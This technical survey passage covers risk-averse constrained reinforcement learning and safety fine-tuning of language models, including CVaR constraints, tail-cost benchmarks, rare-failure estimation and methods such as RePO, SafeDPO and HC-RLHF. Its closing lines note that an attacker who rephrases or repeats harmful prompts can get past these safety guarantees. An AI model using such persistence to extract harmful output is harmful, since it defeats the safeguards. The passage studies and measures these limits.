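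Before the trip, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the trips with a closed bridge. Their average cost is 10 with the detour and 8 with the shortcut, so the best plan is to take the shortcut. At the closed bridge, the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible costs 10 with the detour and 40 with the shortcut. An owner who recalculates there will order the detour, even though the original plan already accounted for the closure.

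Economists call this time inconsistency. It can't arise from an expected cost with a fixed multiplier, because the average over all trips is a weighted average of the averages for open and closed bridges. Reapplying a budget on expected cost midway can also lead to a different plan, but the original plan stays optimal for the multiplier chosen at the start.

One answer is to commit to the original plan. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, this means keeping the threshold ν at its value from the start of the episode, which is 0 here. All costs then count in full, and the shortcut remains the better choice at the bridge. Algorithms that include accumulated cost in the state take this approach.

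In 2015, Chow and other co-workers published another method, which tracks a changing risk level instead of the accumulated cost. At the closed bridge, the level would move from 0.1 to 1, since all trips that reach this point belong to the original worst tenth. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which this method overestimates the value of the available actions and selects a bad one, and proves that the resulting loss has no upper bound. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds that no single policy of this kind can be optimal for every starting α. In its example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there.

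A designer can also replace the original measure with one that applies CVaR again at every step, treating the remaining risk in a state as the cost of arriving there. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, mention such dynamic measures as a time-consistent alternative to their own approach. Under this rule the agent takes the detour at the bridge, as it would have planned from the start. But the minimised number is harder to interpret. Before the trip, the shortcut has a risk of 40, although the worst tenth of trips costs only 8 on average. This is because the measure covers the worst tenth of the worst tenth when there are two stages, and an ever smaller share when there are more.

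Neither answer is correct in general. An owner responsible for the whole fleet has reason to prefer the shortcut, because it does less damage over many trips. But someone standing next to the shortcut when the bridge closes faces a one-in-five chance of serious harm, and that chance is no lower because the bridge is usually open.

### The choice of α

At α = 1, CVaR is the expected cost, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the cost of the worst possible episode. The theory gives no basis for choosing a value between these extremes. For the courier in the crash version with a limit of 4, the allowed share of fast trips equals α (10% at α = 0.1, 1% at α = 0.01 and 0.1% at α = 0.001), so the owner in effect chooses the policy by choosing α.

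Some common choices of α make the constraint quite mild. Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in Safety Gym at α = 0.5, which averages over the worse half of episodes. If costs can't be negative, that average is at most twice the overall average. Any policy with an expected cost of at most 12.5 would therefore meet a CVaR limit of 25, however its costs are distributed.

CVaR gives little weight to events much rarer than α, even when α is small. An episode type with probability q below α makes up q/α of the tail, so it adds only that fraction of its cost to the CVaR. At α = 0.01, a disaster that happens once in a million trips adds one ten-thousandth of its cost. The three routes in the table above all have a CVaR of 400, although their worst outcomes cost 400, 4,000 and 4 million.

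More generally, if costs are never negative, a CVaR limit of d guarantees for any k above d that:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ αd/k

This bound is Markov's inequality with a budget of αd in place of d. With α = 0.01 and d = 4, a disaster with a cost of 40,000 may happen once in a million trips, and one with a cost of 4 million may happen once in 100 million. The bound is 100 times stricter than for an average budget of 4, but it still allows more severe disasters if they are proportionally rarer.

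In the crash version, the CVaR limit of 4 is identical to an average budget of 0.04. An ordinary CMDP would have given the owner the same policy, with no duality gap and no threshold to learn. The two constraints differ when small costs are frequent. In the scuff version, the average budget of 0.04 would cut fast trips to 1%, whereas the CVaR limit allows them all. A CVaR constraint can therefore be strict about large costs without being strict about routine ones, but it does not cap the worst case.

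The courier's crash counts in full only if the owner sets α no higher than the probability of a crash, so the owner needs to know roughly what that probability is. The designer can impose limits at several values of α, but events rarer than the smallest α will still be averaged with milder ones. As α shrinks, fewer sampled episodes fall in the tail, so the usual estimate of CVaR becomes very unstable, as Davar and colleagues stress.

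## Measured tail costs and the estimation of rare events

Benchmark tables usually give the average cost of an episode and omit the costliest episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured those by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs, which gives the CVaR at α = 0.1. A policy counts as tail-safe if this average, its tail cost, is within the usual budget of 25.

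### Five standard algorithms on navigation tasks

None of the five algorithms produced a tail-safe policy on any of the three navigation tasks.

| Task | Algorithm | Average cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
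| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

Only CPO combined an acceptable average with a dangerous tail. The others had already failed at the constraint they were training on.

In a starker example from a later experiment in the same study, a method called OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204 on PointPush1. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so apart from rounding, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for the entire average.

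### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs) trains a network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In the gated version, the policy pursues reward in states that look safe and elsewhere only tries to avoid violations.
- **Budget as state** (4 runs) follows Sauté RL, with the remaining budget as an input to the policy.
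- **A tail-driven multiplier** (12 runs) adjusts λ using the tail of the ten latest episodes instead of their average. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so this signal is very noisy.
- **A quantile critic** (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of the cost still to come and penalises each action for its worst predicted outcomes.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell to almost zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

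These results look like failed learning as much as a conflict between reward and safety. The obstacles in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stayed still would normally incur no cost. A learner with no return and a tail cost of 130 has missed a much safer policy. Each run also trained for at most a million steps, compared with the 10 million that Ray and colleagues used for the same robot in 2019.

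### Success on locomotion tasks

The velocity tasks, which impose speed limits, gave a very different result. OQ-SAC predicts the distribution of future costs and penalises the average of the worst quarter of that distribution. While collecting data, it also shifts its actions towards those that might turn out better than expected. Its multiplier stays fixed within each task, so it is a penalty weight in the sense used so far. The table gives returns, with tail costs in brackets.

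| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (0) | 3,255 (597) | 3,146 (581) |
| Hopper | 877 (1.0) | 1,164 (97) | 517 (18) |
| Ant | 2,656 (0.9) | 2,909 (6.1) | 171 (15) |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (10.7) | 1,273 (6.8) | 551 (54) |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task, including the two where its average tail cost was below 25.

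In these experiments, tail costs could be controlled without penalising the tail itself. When Tetteh and Fleming changed OQ-SAC to penalise the average predicted cost, it remained tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper in all three runs, and its return on Hopper rose to 1,246. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe when trained with a lower budget (10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper), though these were single runs and the return on HalfCheetah fell to 1,693. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

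Markov's inequality makes this less surprising. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall average. A policy with an average cost of 2.5 therefore has a tail cost of at most 25. Training budgets of 5 and 10 don't guarantee a tail cost that low, but they also push the policy toward a lower one.

### Why the two kinds of task differ

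Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a learner can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of them on Walker2d, and the safe episodes had median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

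The number of danger areas in PointGoal1 was changed to vary the task's difficulty, and OQ-SAC was retrained each time with the same penalty weight.

| Danger areas | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost rises steadily with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards, which never learned the task. But each row comes from a single training run, and none is tail-safe, so the experiment doesn't show at what number of hazards control becomes possible.

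The explanation is also hard to separate from the type of task. Tail-safe policies that still earned a good return were found only on locomotion tasks, and every failure to find one was on a navigation task. Locomotion differs from navigation in several ways: the robot can obey a speed limit at any moment by slowing down, its surroundings don't change between episodes, and it doesn't have to find its way past anything. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this confounding and describe the pattern as an association that is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Most of their results are based on three training runs, and each tail cost is based on ten episodes.

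### Better results on navigation

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) had more success with the navigation tails in an earlier study, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced ORAC, the method from which OQ-SAC takes its exploration. They started from WCSAC, which constrains a predicted CVaR, and observed that a risk-averse learner can explore too little to find the safe solution.

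One demonstration uses a small maze with two routes to the goal and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit. But it exceeds the same limit on CVaR at α = 0.05, because the worst 5% of episodes all cost 20.

SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long route in 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared in a tenth of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues report that in the failed runs the learner could get stuck and take neither route, which they attribute to an overestimate of the long route's cost. ORAC collects data with a separate policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost wherever its networks disagree. It found the long route in 100% of runs, and in 80% when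 the guard appeared in a tenth of episodes.

The experiments also used versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, which allows the same share of unsafe steps as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. The results below are for a CVaR limit at α = 0.25, averaged over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each.

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 worst quarter | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 worst quarter |
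|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC met the limit with a return only 7% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. WCSAC did nearly as well, and the differences are within the spread across runs. The worst tenth of episodes can cost at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter, so ORAC's tail cost at α = 0.1 was at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. Among the five standard algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested on PointGoal1, the lowest ratio of tail cost to budget was 4.4. Tail costs in navigation tasks can therefore be controlled, at least in some cases. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five times as many steps and lengthened the simulator's time steps to speed up learning, either of which may explain part of the difference.

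Controlling the tail reduced return more in the third test, which simulates heating a building during random power cuts. The learner can't prevent a cut, but it can keep its battery charged. With a limit of 720 at α = 0.05, ORAC had a tail cost of 703 and WCSAC 700, compared with 861 for SAC-Lagrangian. ORAC's return was −1,299 and WCSAC's was −1,418, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian.

### Results that leave the tail unclear

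Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, whose multiplier follows the CVaR of recent episodes, had the lowest average cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks: all six velocity tasks and one of the four navigation tasks. Keswani and colleagues trained each method five times and tested it on 30 episodes, but they report only average costs in their main results, even though their method is designed to control the tail of the cost distribution.

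The factor of ten from Markov's inequality provides some of the missing information. On HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer, the average costs were 0, 0 and 2.4, so the average tail cost at α = 0.1 can't have exceeded 24. On PointGoal1 the average was 16.9, so the tail cost could have been as high as 169. In a driving simulator with a budget of 0.1 per episode, where each collision or departure from the road costs 1, no method met even the average limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

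Hou and colleagues reported tail costs for BCPPO and six other methods, in 175 training runs on five tasks. In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy met its average budget but its CVaR at α = 0.05 exceeded the same limit. They tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so this CVaR is the cost of the single worst episode. BCPPO had the highest return and the lowest tail cost on the box-pushing task. On the Goal task, a version of PPO that gives extra weight to the costliest sampled episodes had less than a third of BCPPO's tail cost, at almost the same return.

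### How much safe experience proves

All of these measurements concern costs that arise fairly often. If a disaster occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a test of 100 episodes will miss it about 90% of the time, and a test of 1,000 episodes will miss it about 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In the crash version, one trip in 1,000 on the fast route costs 4,000. If the courier robot takes that route 1,000 times and happens not to crash, every kind of constraint looks satisfied.

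| Limited quantity | Estimate from the 1,000 trips | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of a cost above 4 | 0 | 0.1% |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 0 | 400 |

This error also affects the Lagrange multiplier λ. With a budget of 1 and batches of 30 trips, 97% of batches contain no crash, and each of these lowers λ by η (or leaves it at zero), although the route is as dangerous as before. A batch with one crash has a measured average of 133 and raises λ by 132η. These changes are correct on average before the floor at zero is applied. But if λ starts at zero, it stays there until the first crash, and 132 crash-free batches, or almost 4,000 trips, cancel the effect of that crash on λ.

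The owner needs about 3,000 crash-free trips to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below one in 1,000. This is because, if the crash probability is p, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n is about 3/p. If one crash occurs during the test, the owner needs about 4,700 trips in total. The evidence applies only to the policy that made the trips, and training changes the policy after every batch.

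Testing for rare failures can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay upright, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Estimating a failure rate takes more data than detecting one failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

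### Replaying costly experience

A learner that stores its experience can train more often on high-cost steps. Tetteh and Fleming drew a quarter of each critic's training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest costs. This makes better use of disasters already in the data, but it doesn't add new ones.

The sampling rule also distorts frequencies unless the learner corrects for it. Suppose the courier's memory contains only fast trips, and one in 1,000 is a crash. Under the same rule, crashes make up 0.325% of the training batch instead of 0.1%, and a critic trained on this batch without a correction predicts an average cost of 13 instead of 4. This error is cautious, but it would exclude a policy that meets a budget of 4.

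### Disagreement between networks

Another remedy is to train several cost critics from different starting points, often on different random selections of the data, on the assumption that they will disagree where the learner has too little experience. Hou and colleagues penalise actions on which the critics disagree, whereas ORAC steers data collection towards them.

Hou and colleagues tested this assumption by removing a region from the training data and retraining the critics. Disagreement between the critics identified the missing region better than when the same amount of data was removed at random. However, a familiar route can still be dangerous. After 1,000 crash-free trips, the fast route is familiar, so the critics may all predict zero cost for it.

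Another weakness of BCPPO is that its multiplier, λ, scales the disagreement penalty along with the cost. The penalty therefore disappears when λ is zero, which is likely after a long run without crashes. On the Ant task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates, and Hou and colleagues accept that disagreement can't explain all of their results.

### Importance sampling

If the owner knows what makes crashes likely, a simulator can create those conditions more often. Suppose the courier robot crashes only on icy mornings, which account for 1% of trips, and crashes on a tenth of those trips. The owner simulates 1,000 trips, half of them on ice, and sees about 50 crashes instead of one. Icy trips are 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each crash counts as 0.02 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001 per trip, which matches the true rate,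 with a standard error of about 14%.

This works only if the simulated conditions include every way of crashing. If the robot also crashes into delivery vans on one street, and the simulation never sends it there, the estimate will omit those crashes no matter how many trips the owner simulates. Davar and colleagues make a similar point about large financial portfolios, where the right direction to tilt the simulation may be unknown.

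Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which starting positions are risky, using failures from early in training, when agents fail often. Finding a failure of the finished agent with this network took a median of 33 episodes on the humanoid task, compared with 110,000 with random tests. In a driving simulator, it took 5 instead of 1,000. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its earlier, weaker versions. If training has removed the common failures and left an unrelated one, using the network may make the search less likely to find it.

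A common safeguard is to draw some of the trips from ordinary conditions, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) do. If a tenth of trips are ordinary, no trip can have a weight above ten. The estimate is then correct on average even if the search overlooked some failures, but a simulation of realistic length may still contain none of those failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, in which an adaptive search easily misses the third and so gets the failure probability wrong. When the search samples a region too rarely, the few failures found there receive very large weights, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then collapse.

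### Extrapolating from large losses to larger ones

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates costs beyond any in the data from the pattern of the merely large ones. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(C > u + y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and a larger shape parameter ξ means that extreme costs are more common. Davar and colleagues fit σ and ξ to the observed excesses and use them to calculate the tail cost:

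CVaR_α(C) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), where s = P(C > u)/α

Suppose 5% of trips cost more than 10, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5. The estimated average cost of the worst 1 in 1,000 trips is then 141. The fit can provide this estimate even if the data contain too few such trips to average directly. The estimate is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ, and would be 97 at ξ = 0.4 and 220 at ξ = 0.6. If ξ reaches 1, the average is infinite.

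A low threshold includes ordinary costs that don't follow the Pareto pattern, while a high one leaves few excesses to fit. Davar and colleagues automate the choice with a statistical test of fit. In one experiment, they estimated the average of the worst 0.2% of costs from 2,000 samples, for which plain averaging uses only four observations. Extrapolation found the best policy setting faster, especially when the costs had heavy tails. It also did better in choosing how far to hedge a financial option, though neither method converged exactly to the best answer. Their algorithm changes one policy parameter at a time, so it doesn't scale to neural networks.

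The 2023 paper *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* added a Pareto tail to a critic's predictions. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to constrained learning in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, EVO, fits a Pareto distribution to the costs above the average and requires the average plus a high quantile of the excess to stay within the budget. They trained it six times per task for 10 million steps and report zero constraint violations after the policy became feasible. The supporting graphs show average costs below 25, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the budget.

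EVO's tail estimate is also less reliable than the theory behind it suggests. The theory requires a high threshold, but EVO uses the average, and some fits used only 10 to 20 samples. To obtain more samples, Gao and colleagues reuse old costs and multiply each by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's. If the new policy is half as likely to take an action that costs 100, EVO records a cost of 50. This gives the right average, but the new policy still incurs costs of 100, half as often. EVO may keep costs low because its constraint is stricter than a limit on the average, whether or not its tail estimate is accurate.

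Extrapolation assumes that the worst outcomes are larger versions of outcomes already in the data. Wear, delays and financial losses may fit this assumption. The courier's crash does not, because no trip has a cost between 0 and 4,000. Even if the robot often scraped walls, at costs from 1 to 10, a curve fitted to those costs would provide no information about a crash with a different cause.

A graded measure of near misses can sometimes supply data on events too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a language model responds to each query with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability may be one in 10,000 even if no sampled response has shown the behaviour. They convert the probabilities to a scale on which extreme value theory predicts a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest,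 and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. They assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the test contained, so the forecasts don't cover new kinds of attack invented after release.

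## Constraints on single responses and on the tail in language models

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a language model's responses across all prompts. A designer could instead apply the limit to each prompt, to every response, or to the worst share of responses. Suppose an assistant receives two prompts equally often. Its responses to the first always have a cost of −10. Its responses to the second have a cost of −5 nine times out of ten and +5 otherwise, so 5% of all its responses are harmful.

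| What must cost at most 0 | Cost for this assistant | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| The average response | −7 | Yes |
| The average response to each prompt | −10 and −4 | Yes |
| The worst 10% of responses, on average | 0 | Yes, exactly |
| The worst 5% of responses, on average | 5 | No |
| Every response | Up to 5 | No |

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses a range between those in the first two rows. It sets a separate constraint for each category of harm, because a model that looks safe on average can still be unsafe in a few categories.

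### Keeping safe responses from offsetting harmful ones

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose against "safety compensation", aims at the last row. It replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging:

maximise E[ r(x,y) − λ max(0, c(x,y)) ] − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

A harmless response now counts as 0 however cautious it is, so it can't offset a harmful one. For the assistant above, the average of max(0, c) is 0.25, and it would be zero only if no response had a cost above 0.

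Even when the average E[max(0, c)] is above zero, it limits the tail. By Markov's inequality, the share of responses that cost k or more is at most E[max(0, c)]/k. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with ν = 0 shows that the costliest fraction α of responses costs at most E[max(0, c)]/α on average.

In each round, RePO generates a batch of responses and splits it by the sign of the cost c. It trains on the reward r alone for the safe responses and on (r − λc)/(1 + λ) for the others. Then λ rises in proportion to the batch's average of max(0, c), up to a ceiling, and never falls.

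Peng and colleagues don't regard this λ as a Lagrange multiplier. The duality theorem requires a policy strictly below the limit, which is zero here, and no policy can make the average of max(0, c) negative. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the weight of a response with a cost of 5 by e^(−5λ/β). This factor stays above zero when λ has a ceiling, so RePO makes harmful responses rarer but can't rule them out.

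The experiments compare RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
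| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost almost 7 below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its responses exceeded the limit. RePO cut that share to 8.5%. These figures, however, come from the cost model that RePO trained against. GPT-4, which judged responses to a largely different set of prompts, rated 28% to 31% of RePO's responses unsafe.

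Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), from Pandit and colleagues, also charges only for violations, but it takes the average first:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − λ max(0, E[c(x,y)] − d)

Here λ is fixed, as in the exact penalties described earlier. At d = 0, the assistant in the example would incur no penalty, because its average cost is below the limit. The cost model in CS-RLHF is a classifier whose scores lie between 0 and 1, so no response has a negative cost. Harmless responses can still offset harmful ones in the average. With a limit of 0.1, nine responses that score 0 allow one that scores 1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle.

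Their theorem is that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of λ ≥ R/ε keeps the average cost of the best policy within ε of the limit. The usual argument needs twice that weight, because the best policy scores at least as well as the constrained optimum, so its penalty can't exceed its advantage in reward, which may be as large as 2R. The stated weight is enough if rewards are never negative. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, chosen by trying several values without knowing R, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained.

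Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, take the limit on every response literally. The best policy then gives unsafe responses a probability of zero and distributes the rest as usual, in proportion to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). To approximate it, they edit the preference data and leave the training method, DPO, almost unchanged:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
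- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

SafeDPO needs the safety labels but no reward model or cost model. Kim and colleagues prove that the edited objective has the same optimum as the original problem if the starting model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt. But a language model's output layer can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so training can only approach this optimum. The Beaver cost model classified between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses as safe for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

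Kim and colleagues also add a margin that widens the gap between the safe and the unsafe response in a mixed pair. *BSO* (2026), which presents a competing method, calls this margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. That description is compatible with Kim and colleagues' proof that the margin doesn't change the optimum, although very large margins did reduce helpfulness in training.

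### A statistical test of the average

Training measures the average cost on a finite sample, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside and then proceeds as follows:

1. Train on the other prompts with a Lagrange multiplier, under the stricter limit "average cost plus K standard deviations ≤ d".
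2. Generate a response to each of the n held-out prompts, and calculate the mean m and standard deviation s of their costs.
3. Release the model if m + ts/√n ≤ d, where t comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For a chosen δ, the probability that this procedure releases a model whose true average cost exceeds d is at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large n.

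With δ = 0.1, 4,000 held-out prompts and a standard deviation of 15, the safety margin is only 0.3. A model with a measured average of −0.5 would pass a limit of 0, although nearly half of its responses might have a positive cost, as with C-DPO. The test makes the average reliable but doesn't limit the cost of single responses. The training limit discourages extreme costs more strongly, because K is larger for small batches. With batches of 64 responses and the published settings, K would be about 0.7.

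Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times at δ = 0.1 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it never released an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 runs without a failure would be about 4%. They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, in one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

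### Limits on the distribution and on its tail

A model is safer than its predecessor in a strong sense if, for every threshold k, its responses are no more likely to have a cost above k. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It implies that neither the average cost nor the CVaR at any α is higher.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a constraint on it, in a method they call RAD. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed, RAD requires:

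∫ w(q) max(0, Q_old(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the old model is the one before reinforcement learning. The weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights count every part equally, while putting weight only on the top share α corresponds to CVaR. During training, RAD samples responses, estimates the quantiles of their costs and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. It obtains smooth gradients from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest transport cost.

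This constraint adds up improvements and ignores deteriorations, so it is weaker than dominance. Suppose every response of the old model costs 0, while 90% of the new model's responses cost −20 and 10% cost +50. With equal weights, the improvement is 18, which exceeds the κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the worst tenth now costs 50 instead of 0. A constraint with CVaR weights at α = 0.1 would reject this model but could accept a similar trade within the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues note that the tail is sure to improve by κ only if the deteriorations vanish, and they report that these typically approach zero late in training.

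RAD was tested in seven versions, each trained three times on a 3-billion-parameter model. The cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before either method was applied. The version with equal weights reached 92%, but its results varied widely between runs. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as expected from a constraint that doesn't cover ordinary responses.

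Other work puts CVaR in the objective and sets no budget. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* introduced this with a method that trains on the lowest-scoring responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend it in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. For each prompt, they take the average score of the worst share α of responses, after subtracting the KL penalty, and they maximise the mean of this value over prompts. Good answers to one prompt can therefore still offset bad answers to another.

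Their model takes α as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. A second network predicts the threshold of the tail for each prompt and each α. In the main safety experiment, with a 70-million-parameter model, they compared it with models trained by the earlier method at a single α. The worst fifth of responses had these average costs:

| Training | Worst fifth | Worst four fifths |
|---|---|---|
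| Fixed α = 0.1 | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Adjustable α | −8.54 | −9.19 |

Training on a small tail improved the tail without worsening the broader average. But the reward in this task was the negative of the cost, so the experiment doesn't measure helpfulness, and a model could score well by refusing everything. The smallest α in the training grid was 0.1, a much larger tail than the rare catastrophes that motivate the method.

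### New prompts, attacks and errors in the cost model

The theorems differ in what they limit and in what they assume.

| Method | Quantity limited | Prompts covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Cost of every response | Training prompts | Exact optimum, no ceiling on λ |
| SafeDPO | Probability of any unsafe response | Prompts in the preference data | Exact optimum, correct labels |
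| CS-RLHF | Average cost | Training mix | Exact optimum, large enough λ |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost | Mix of held-out prompts | Same mix after release |
| RAD | Weighted improvement on the old model | Training mix | No deterioration at any quantile |

Only the HC-RLHF guarantee applies to the network that training produces. The RePO, SafeDPO and CS-RLHF theorems describe the ideal solution of an optimisation problem, which training may not reach.

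As with LARA, a limit on the average can fail once dangerous prompts become more common. A model that met the limit on every response would still meet it even if the mix of prompts changed. Neither kind of limit covers prompts outside the data. Chittepu and colleagues state that the HC-RLHF guarantee may fail if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

None of the theorems covers an attacker who chooses prompts for their effect and can try repeatedly. If 4% of responses to a prompt are harmful, a user who asks 20 times has a 56% chance of receiving at least one.

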